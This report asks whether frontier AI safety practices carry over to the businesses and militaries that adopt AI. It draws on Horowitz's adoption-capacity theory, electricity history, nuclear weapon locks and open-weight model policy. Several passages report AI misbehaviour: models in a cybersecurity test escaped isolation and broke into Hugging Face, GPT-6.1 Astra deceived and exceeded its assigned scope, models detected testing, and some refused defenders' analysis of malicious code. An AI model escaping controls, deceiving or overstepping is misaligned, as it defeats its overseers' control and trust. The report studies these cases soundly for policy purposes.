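# Do Frontier AI Safety Practices Spread to the Organisations That Adopt the Technology?

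## What safety practices are and how AI capabilities spread

Frontier AI safety practices are the steps that leading AI developers take to find, limit or monitor serious risks from their models. They include testing for dangerous abilities, training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring customers, and forbidding certain uses by contract. AI capabilities spread beyond the companies that first build them as other developers catch up and as businesses, governments and armed forces adopt the technology, sometimes using it on a larger scale than the original developer. It is less clear whether the safety practices spread too and, if they do not, whether the original developer's precautions still reduce the risks.

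On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, given suitable tools, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, somebody will offer a downloadable model about as capable as Astra by autumn 2027. It will have safeguards like OpenAI's only if its developer adds them. A firm or army that is good at adopting new tools may also get more out of that model than OpenAI's customers got out of Astra.

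The *originator* of a capability is the organisation or country that first develops it. An *adopter* takes up a capability that someone else developed, and *diffusion* is the spread of a technology or practice from its originator to others. *Integration* is the work of fitting a technology into an organisation's training, procedures, command and equipment so that it works at scale. This can take years, even though downloading a model may take only an afternoon. It also requires money and organisational flexibility, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity.

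No single text seems to address quite this question, so this report draws on studies of military innovation, the history of nuclear weapons safety, research on downloadable models, and company and government documents. These sources suggest three answers. The first is that the adopting organisation decides how safely it uses a technology, whatever the originator did. The second is that the originator's practices carry over, through its example or through the product. The third is that practices may not spread, but the originator's lead gives time to prepare.

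### Four kinds of safety practice

Developers tend to list their safety practices together. OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025) named external testing, evaluations, security controls, usage policies and monitoring in one sentence. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) sorted the company's safeguards by stage instead: isolated test environments during research, behavioural tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Sorting by stage suits a company managing its own models, but for studying diffusion it is more useful to sort practices by where they are located, because that determines what an adopter receives.

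Some safeguards are built into the model. Developers usually train a model on a very large body of text and then adjust it with human feedback. People rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Refusal training, done at the same stage, makes the model turn down harmful requests. Developers also write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a refusal, and train the model to resist them. They can also filter the training data, for example by leaving out virology papers, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and that sorting large datasets is costly and prone to error. OpenAI applied some protections of this kind to its gpt-oss models, which it released for download in August 2025. It reported that even versions it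 had deliberately retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its high capability thresholds.

Developers apply other practices through the service they run. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can screen inputs and outputs, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and send a correction to every user at once. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. The company expanded this monitoring after an incident in July 2026. In that incident, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

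Other safety practices are organisational, chiefly tests and thresholds that a model must meet before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced its risks. At the "Critical" level, this requirement also applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The tests cover much more than dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, covers jailbreaks, deception of users and obedience to restrictions, as well as outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research.

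In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relates that the Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, attributing it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and that OpenAI confirmed this the same day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described what the company considered high levels of deception, and the model also went beyond its assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions.

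OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had a set of tests, a standard, and managers willing to miss a launch date, none of which is part of the model. A company with the same model and a lower standard could have released it on schedule. OpenAI also lost little by stopping the release, since it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor models, on 17 November. It had already accepted delays to training in August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

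Use restrictions are rules about what a customer may do with a model. Examples include OpenAI's usage policies and the licence of BLOOM, a model whose makers released its weights, data and code together. Use restrictions oblige customers to comply but, unlike monitoring, give nobody a way to notice a breach.

### Five routes by which capability spreads

The most direct route is to download a model's weights, the numerical parameters that it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Such models are often called "open source", usually inaccurately, because most developers keep the training data and code to themselves. An adopter can produce a *derivative model* by training the downloaded model further on its own examples. The same technique can undo refusal training. Release is also irreversible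 because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, hosting platforms can take down a file but not the copies people have already made. Stolen weights would spread capability in much the same way, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. The adopter sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. The new model has its own weights, and it may not be obvious which model it was distilled from. Researchers are still working on methods to tell whether one model derives from another.

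With paid access under contract, the originator keeps the weights and the adopter sends requests over the internet, through an application or from its own software. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through this access. There may be other companies between the originator and the adopter. OpenAI distinguishes the developer of a model from the inference provider that hosts and runs it, the deployer that offers it to the public, and the user.

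Independent re-creation happens when another developer trains a comparable model itself. This is expensive, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but it requires nobody's permission. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to American restrictions partly because of what foreign developers can do. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports his view that once capable models are freely available, limits on American companies are unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting similar abilities.

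Published research makes AI capabilities easier to re-create, because papers, technical reports and code help later developers avoid some of the originator's mistakes. Safety methods can spread in the same way. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for safety cases. These are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, common in aviation and nuclear power. Any developer can read and follow the guidelines, but reading them does not provide the *tacit knowledge* behind them, the know-how that people pick up by working with experienced colleagues and find hard to write down.

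Adopters combine these routes. A company might start with downloaded weights, improve them with another model's outputs, and take its training methods from published papers.

### Which practices can survive which route

The entries below follow from how each practice works. They concern what is possible in principle, and actual adopters may preserve less.

| Practice | Downloaded weights | Distillation | Paid access | Independent re-creation | Published research |
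|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the model | Yes, but the adopter can weaken or remove it | In part, if the copied outputs include refusals | Yes | No | As a method to repeat |
| Run on the developer's service | No | No, though monitoring may detect the copying | Yes | No | As a method to repeat |
| Tests and thresholds of the organisation | Only for the version released | No | Yes | No | As a written procedure |
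| Use restrictions | As licence terms that are hard to enforce | No, though a contract may forbid the copying | Yes, and the originator can cut off access | No | As wording to copy |

Paid access is the only route that lets the originator keep all four kinds of practice in force, but even then the originator does not control everything. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software around a model that turns a chatbot into an agent that can act by itself. An adopter often builds that software during integration and chooses which files and tools the agent can access. A model that behaves well in the originator's tests may therefore still be unsafe in the adopter's system.

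The differences between safety practices are greatest when an adopter downloads the model's weights. Monitoring on the developer's servers does not cover a copy running on someone else's computer. Refusals do carry over, but the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold, and further training can bring it out. Filtering the training data gives more durable protection, because the adopter has to teach the model the missing material. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

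A "no" in the table means that the practice does not transfer automatically. An adopter that re-creates a model can still train it to refuse, write its own thresholds and monitor its own users. An inference provider that hosts an open-weight model can also monitor its use, even though the originator cannot. OpenAI has proposed that governments require providers, deployers and users, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. This matters because originators already cannot see much of the use of their models. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites. These figures cover only one marketplace and do not measure AI use as a whole.

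### Copying a practice, keeping it and reducing harm

People who claim that safety practices do or do not spread often conflate three questions: whether an adopter copies a practice, whether it keeps the practice under pressure, and whether the practice reduces harm. Copying is the easiest to observe. For instance, anyone can count the twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. But publishing a framework is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

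In the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI applied its own standards and gave up a planned launch. This is evidence about whether developers keep their safety practices, but it is weaker evidence about whether adopters would, because the standards were OpenAI's own and it had a replacement ready within weeks. A smaller developer with one product, or an armed force at war, would face a different choice.

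A company can follow a safety practice faithfully and still get little protection from it. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer may run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous ability. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, it first turned to commercial American models, but Hall reports that they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which an attacker could also have downloaded. Refusals may still stop people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. Conversely, a precaution that no adopter copies may reduce harm if it delays a dangerous capability long enough for others to repair the systems it threatens.

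## The view that the adopting organisation decides

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first valued it mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. If AI follows the same pattern, the safety of a model in use depends mostly on the organisation using it and only slightly on the company that built it. The best support for this view is Horowitz's research on why some armed forces adopt an innovation successfully while others with access to the same equipment do not.

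### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz set out his theory in the book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading armed forces fight, including the training and organisation that make a weapon effective. According to the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz dates the spread of an innovation from its "demonstration point", when the first user shows other states what it can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, look for a counter to it, form alliances or stay neutral. In Horowitz's account, the outcome depends largely on how much money and organisational change adoption requires.

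*Financial intensity* is the amount of resources an organisation must mobilise to adopt the innovation. It depends mainly on the price of each unit of hardware and is lower when the technology also has civilian uses.

*Organisational capital* is the stock of non-technical strengths that helps an organisation change how it works. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) says that for an armed force it consists of doctrine, education and training. Horowitz proposes three ways to estimate it before an innovation appears, to avoid inferring an organisation's capacity from its later success. The first is how much the organisation experiments, and the second is whether it defines its task by a goal or by a method. The US Army in Vietnam, for example, emphasised overwhelming firepower, which made it harder to adopt counterinsurgency methods. The third is age, because older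 organisations tend to have more levels of decision-making, more people who can veto a change and more people whose standing depends on existing methods.

A higher requirement of either kind slows the spread of an innovation and makes a state less likely to adopt it. Horowitz chose cases in which the two requirements differ. The ratings below come from the Yale review, and most of the outcomes come from Air University Press' review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

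| Innovation | Financial intensity | Organisational capital required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most naval powers gave up competing, relied on allies, or built submarines and missiles to counter carriers |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The major powers moved further ahead, though falling costs later let in new adopters |
| Battleships with all big guns | Medium | Medium | Older fleets lost value, which helped newer naval powers such as Germany |
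| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Leading older groups did not take it up at first, while some newer groups did |

Costly innovations therefore favour rich states, but innovations that require major reorganisation can work against them because large bureaucracies are slow to change. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes a shift of power towards "smaller and more nimble actors" in such cases. The first user of such an innovation also tends to keep its advantage for longer.

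Suicide bombing is Horowitz's example of an innovation that is cheap but disruptive. The materials for one bomb cost about $150, by a common estimate. The organisational changes were much harder, since a group had to alter its recruitment and training and accept the loss of members. Hezbollah began its campaign in 1982, the year it formed. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were all well established by then, and none of them adopted the tactic in the short or medium term. Al-Qaeda had plenty of money, and its lack of much history running its own operations left it free to choose new methods. Before the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa, it sent operatives to Hezbollah to acquire tacit knowledge of the tactic.

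### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible, rather than to a single weapon. That makes the spread of AI harder to predict, and Horowitz described two scenarios for it.

In one of Horowitz's scenarios, military uses grow out of commercial products. Companies can profit by copying their rivals and selling abroad, and some publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, but running it takes much less. Military uses would then spread quickly, and the advantage of being first would shrink. Horowitz also noted that researchers who publish safety findings to prevent dangerous failures make their algorithms easier to copy.

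In the other scenario, the most important military uses have no close civilian equivalent. Software that coordinates a battle at machine speed might be an example. Even image recognition, which has civilian uses, may need extra protection against hacking and deception before an army can rely on it. Military AI would then spread slowly, and competition would centre on the leading powers. Downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, which fits the commercial scenario better, at least for general abilities such as writing code.

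In either case, Horowitz expected some armed forces to benefit more from the technology than others. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone footage automatically, was relatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten any high-status military occupation. Swarms of cheap drones would be harder to adopt, since they could reduce the importance of pilots and expensive aircraft. Horowitz cited the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers autonomously. Uses that demand this much change may favour the few forces able to reorganise, even if everyone can obtain the software, much as Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940 but Germany combined them better.

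### Electricity as a precedent

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that commercial technology evens out military power. In *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), they studied electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses across the economy and depends on changes in related technologies. They argue that such technologies affect many areas of the armed forces at once, partly by raising industrial productivity, and that the largest effects take decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radios until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to integrate radio fully because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

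In Ding and Dafoe's account, armed forces gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia's army sponsored electrical research and trained scientists, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had few skilled electricians and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and German forces could read Russian marching orders. Britain, with a much larger electrical industry, had effective wireless communications in the same war.

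Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Here Russia came closer to Britain. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15 in total. This makes Russia's poverty a less likely explanation, although sinkings are a rough measure of capability and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

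If AI followed electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about how evenly AI will spread, but they all agree that obtaining a technology is only the first step. Ding and Dafoe also suggest a complication for the view that the adopter decides, since an army that depends on civilian engineers may pick up some of their habits, including their safety practices.

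### From military power to safety

Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe explain the spread of military power. They do not conclude that adopters' safety practices will override those of originators, but someone could build that argument from their work:

1. The effects of a technology depend mainly on how an organisation integrates it.
2. Organisations that integrate a technology well rewrite the procedures for using it.
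3. Most safety practices are procedures.
4. Therefore, the adopter's safety practices prevail over the originator's.

Adoption-capacity theory makes this conclusion more worrying. According to Horowitz, organisations with few levels of decision and few people able to veto a change adopt disruptive innovations more easily. A safety review adds a level of decision, and it works only if someone has the power to veto. OpenAI could stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had such a review. The organisations that adopt a powerful model fastest may therefore be the least able to stop themselves from using it unsafely.

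### How far effects depend on integration

American experience gives the first premise a good deal of support. The United States appropriated about $1 trillion for defence in 2026, yet its armed forces have been slow to adopt autonomous systems. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines why, using autonomous drones as its main example. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry and the Ukrainian armed forces, among others. He groups the barriers under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

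More money would remove only some of these barriers. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. Units also received the drones without new doctrine or guidance on how to use them.

The Army's attempts to pair helicopters with drones went wrong in a different way. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that constantly experimented and upgraded its equipment teamed drones with Apache helicopters, and one commander reported that the mission success rate rose from 80 to as much as 95 per cent. But from 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, and used it mainly to help the pilots see more. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows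 behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. The failure was partly due to the Shadow's technical faults, and the programme lasted so long because the Army was reluctant to hear complaints from its units.

Software that fits existing work can spread much faster. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the number of targets processed a day rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 after the Maven system began using computer vision. Adding Anthropic's model Claude raised the figure to 5,000. Horowitz's 2018 analysis would predict this, since Maven speeds up work that officers already do. The increase also weakens the argument about safety, because an AI system can increase the scale of military force before the organisation has changed much.

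The statistical evidence for adoption-capacity theory is disputed. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli re-examined suicide bombing in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and argued that groups adopted the tactic to overcome technologically superior enemies. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and the Gillis defended their criticism in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing*.

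Horowitz's data covered 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had adopted suicide bombing. He calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted only one year counted as 23 years old. The Gillis pointed out that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have adopted suicide bombing because it was already prominent, rather than because young organisations are flexible. The Gillis considered size a better measure of flexibility than age. They also objected that Horowitz had assumed every group wanted to use the tactic, and so counted every group that did not adopt it as unable to. When they accounted for how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, the theory's key variable was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in seven of their nine models.

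Horowitz answered that his theory depended on whether a group had formed before or after 1981, around the time the tactic first appeared, and not on the group's size. He also criticised the use of armoured vehicles as a measure of the enemy's strength, because most suicide attacks hit stationary targets such as bases and police stations. The Gillis accepted that the measure was imperfect, but said he had still not separated the ability to adopt from the wish to do so.

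The Gillis are right that the data cannot separate the two, but their objection weakens the wider theory only a little, because they agree that organisation affects the spread of military innovations in general and they found organisational obstacles to the spread of drones. Their distinction is also useful for thinking about safety. A company that does not monitor its AI system may lack the skill, in which case training would help, or it may see no reason to monitor it.

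The Yale review argues that organisational capacity is defined so loosely that an observer could infer it from successful adoption, which would make the explanation circular. It also suggests that an old organisation may have survived because it adapts well.

Some technologies need little integration to be dangerous. Horowitz, as Air University Press quotes him, considered even rudimentary nuclear weapons "instruments of enormous power". A downloaded model that can find and exploit software flaws might be similarly dangerous, on a smaller scale. An army needs training, doctrine and logistics to use such a model throughout a war, but a criminal group may need only one successful intrusion. Integration therefore explains sustained military performance better than it explains one-off harm.

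### Whether adopters rewrite safety procedures

Armed forces change their safety procedures when they want new technology quickly. According to Steckler, Ukraine used to take one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, but after 2022 it cut this to as little as two weeks. Its drones are cheap enough to abandon if they fail. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its testing office and 80 per cent to its budget, though the United States was not fighting for its survival. Both cases involve armed forces relaxing their own rules, so they suggest only indirectly that an adopter under pressure would relax an originator's rules at least as readily.

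Adopters can also make their procedures stricter. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An adopter's existing procedures can prevail even if it doesn't rewrite them. The Army fitted the Shadow into its existing way of flying helicopters, and kept to its own habits even though this worked badly.

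The second premise has exceptions. Before 1898, the US Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts, while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Separate power systems became expensive, and the Army eventually accepted the commercial standard. Ding and Dafoe use this to show how far armed forces depend on civilian industry. A safety feature built into a commercial standard might reach an army in the same way, provided removing it cost more than keeping it.

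Adopters may also copy procedures deliberately. Horowitz's 2018 article cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which found that armed forces often imitate more powerful ones even when this does not suit their needs. When adopters learn from an originator's staff, as al-Qaeda learned from Hezbollah, they are likely to learn some of its procedures along with its techniques.

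### Whether most safety practices are procedures

The third premise is the weakest as a general claim about frontier AI. Tests and release thresholds are clearly procedures, and use restrictions need procedures to enforce them. But refusal training and data filtering change the model itself, and monitoring is partly a technical system. The premise is much closer to true for an adopter that downloads the weights, because it has to organise any protection not built into the model itself. Even then, counting practices does not show how much each one matters, since filtering out dangerous training data could prevent more harm than several layers of review.

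Procedures play a larger role in armed forces. An Army aviation unit needs an approved schedule, a risk assessment, a mission briefing, maintenance inspections and preflight checks before an average flight with a medium-sized drone such as the Shadow. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Steckler notes that it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. An AI developer has little say in any of this unless it negotiates contract terms about how the military may use its model.

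### What the adopter does not decide

Even if all three premises were true, the adopter's practices would govern only what happens after it obtains the technology. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra kept that model from every customer, however careful. An originator's choices also affect which faults a model has when it arrives. An adopter can look for those faults but may not know where to look, because it did not train the model.

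The adopter may also be more cautious than the argument suggests. Steckler expects the use of military AI to depend on how much commanders and soldiers trust it. During the US Navy's fighting with Houthi forces in 2024, one warship's captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Poor testing can also harm the adopter. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

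An armed force therefore has good reasons of its own to look for faults that endanger its troops or missions. It has less reason to look for risks that fall mainly on outsiders, such as criminals stealing a model. How well it guards against those risks may depend largely on whether the originator's precautions come with the technology.

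## The view that the originator's practices carry over

An adopter that gives no thought to safety may still get some safeguards from its supplier. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes, a hospital that downloads the model gets those refusals too. The developer's tests, release thresholds and monitoring do not come with the download. They spread only if adopters copy them, come to regard them as normal, read about them or learn them from someone.

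### Imitation, norms and shared research

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983) that organisations in an established field grow more alike even as their managers try to change them. They attributed this to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads companies to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn similar standards in training and take them from job to job.

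AI safety practices could spread in at least three ways. A government can make monitoring a condition of a contract, and a start-up unsure how to release a risky model can follow OpenAI's procedure. A safety researcher who changes employers brings tacit knowledge that the written procedure leaves out.

However, imitators do not necessarily copy the practices that work. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examined how firms chose an investment bank to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Firms copied choices that were common, choices that certain kinds of firm had made, and choices that had turned out well, but the last only when the results were very conspicuous. Uncertainty did not make them copy successful choices more often. Safety practices are hard to learn this way because the accidents they prevent are hard to observe. An AI developer may therefore copy a famous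 competitor's policy and miss the less visible work that makes it effective.

An organisation may also copy the policy and then ignore it. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, a 1977 article in the American Journal of Sociology, describes organisations that adopt the structures other people expect of them but don't follow them closely in their actual work, because doing so could make the work less efficient. An AI company could, for example, set up a safety board to reassure customers but rarely send it a difficult decision.

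The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how norms, or standards of behaviour, spread between states. In their account, campaigners first persuade some governments to accept a new norm. Once about a third of states have accepted it, others tend to follow more quickly because their leaders want legitimacy and the good opinion of their peers. Eventually people stop debating the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, but about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

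AI capabilities spread much faster than that, so a norm could arrive after the danger it was meant to prevent. Norms can spread quickly, as the campaign against landmines showed in the 1990s, but Finnemore and Sikkink point out that some states matter more than others. A landmine ban needs the support of the countries that produce landmines. Similarly, a norm for releasing AI models needs the support of the few developers whose models most people download, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in their safety practices and no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly.

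Shared research avoids some of these difficulties because a developer can use a method without accepting anyone else's norms. In May 2026 a meeting in Singapore led to a joint agenda for AI safety research. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They argued that competitors could share much of this research with little disadvantage to themselves. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that lack of knowledge is only part of the problem.

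### Hedlin's case for safer open-weight models

Hedlin (2026) argues for this view in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, written on 24 September, when President Trump received President Xi in Washington and some AI safety experts were predicting a ban on open-weight models. Hedlin thinks a ban would be a mistake because most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and if American developers left the market, Chinese developers would supply the rest of the world.

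Hedlin does not expect closed American models to win those customers back either. Open-weight models are often cheaper, and businesses like being able to adapt them and keep confidential data on their own computers. Open-weight models are also close behind closed ones in some dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

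Hedlin wants the United States to supply open-weight models that are safer from the start. American developers would remove dangerous cyber and biological capabilities or add protections that users cannot easily strip out, and everyone who downloaded the models would inherit these changes. Hedlin argues that the United States is well placed to do this because it has an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity and produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, compared with China's 35.

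The plan has three parts. First, the federal government would promise to pay developers tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that met set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Second, federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would give preference to secure American open-weight ones. Third, the leading closed developers would consider selling distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the closed models' outputs.

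Hedlin also hopes to influence Chinese developers directly. The United States could share new safety methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. It would also be in a better position to negotiate limits on advanced open-weight models if it had such models itself, because both countries would be accepting similar limits. If only China had them, an American proposal to regulate them would look like an attempt to damage Chinese industry.

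### Whether users would prefer the safer model

Hedlin's plan works only if the safeguards survive modification by the people who download the model. Even data filtering, the most durable safeguard so far, works better against some dangers than others. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also hope that technical safeguards can make open models safer, but they would combine these safeguards with new standards and efforts to prepare society for misuse.

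Users would also have to choose the safer model, and most will probably judge it by price and performance. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, September 2026) warned that America's bet on its most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A federal subsidy could make American models competitive on price. Competing on performance is harder, because some dangerous knowledge is also useful. Few businesses would miss detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious, but many employ people to find flaws in software. Refusals to analyse malicious code have already driven Hugging Face to a Chinese model. Removing biological capabilities is therefore less likely to drive customers away than removing cyber capabilities.

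Customers also care whether a supplier is reliable. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline worldwide for 18 days after the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on them on 12 June. This helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off a product they relied on. The episode supports Hedlin's preference for open weights, since no government can switch off a copy a customer has already downloaded.

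Even a customer who wanted the safer model might have trouble identifying it. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews of AI models apparently excluded open-weight ones, whether Chinese or American. Hedlin's payment scheme could partly fill this gap if the government tested the models against its safety criteria before paying for them.

People planning an attack will look for the most capable model with the fewest restrictions, however many safer ones are available. Hedlin's plan would therefore do most to prevent accidents and casual misuse. Stopping determined attackers would require Chinese developers to make their models safer too.

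Some adopters will train their own models instead of downloading one. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. A government that trains its own model does not inherit the safeguards in an American one. It would have to learn the safety methods and want to use them, so the history of safety cooperation between rivals is relevant.

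### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-documented transfers of safety technology between rivals involve nuclear weapons. A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the correct code. Around 1960 the United States had many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on its allies' aircraft and missiles. The warheads were legally in American custody, but sometimes only a few guards kept an allied crew from using them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs installed on American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

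The first PALs were fairly simple switches that kept part of the arming system disconnected until someone entered a short numerical code. Engineers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon, where a thief would struggle to bypass it, and made many versions disable themselves after several wrong codes. PALs protect against unauthorised use, while other devices reduce the risk that a fire or plane crash will cause a nuclear explosion.

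Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) uses archival records to study when the United States shared nuclear safety technology. A country has an interest in preventing accidents with its rival's weapons, since it might be the victim or mistake the explosion for an attack. Ding argues that this interest is not always enough, because some technologies are harder to share than others. A government can disclose a simple idea from a distance, but sharing a complex device requires specialists from both countries to work together closely, and rivals often do not trust each other enough to allow that.

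### What the United States shared and what it withheld

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new American coded locks for nuclear weapons in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet officials to learn about them. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch was worth building, they could design one without American parts or engineers. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but it is hard to tell how much the speech contributed, since Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep their officers from using nuclear weapons without permission.

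France, an American ally, received much more. President Nixon approved cooperation on nuclear weapons safety in 1971, and the two countries' specialists discussed French weapons in detail over the following years. American law restricted what the American specialists could reveal. The political scientist Richard Ullman reported in 1989 that they got around this through "negative guidance", in which French scientists explained their plans and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong. This help went well beyond safety and improved the French arsenal.

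The United States refused to share PALs with China. The devices had become much more complex by the early 1990s, and David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration had feared teaching Chinese scientists too much about American weapons.

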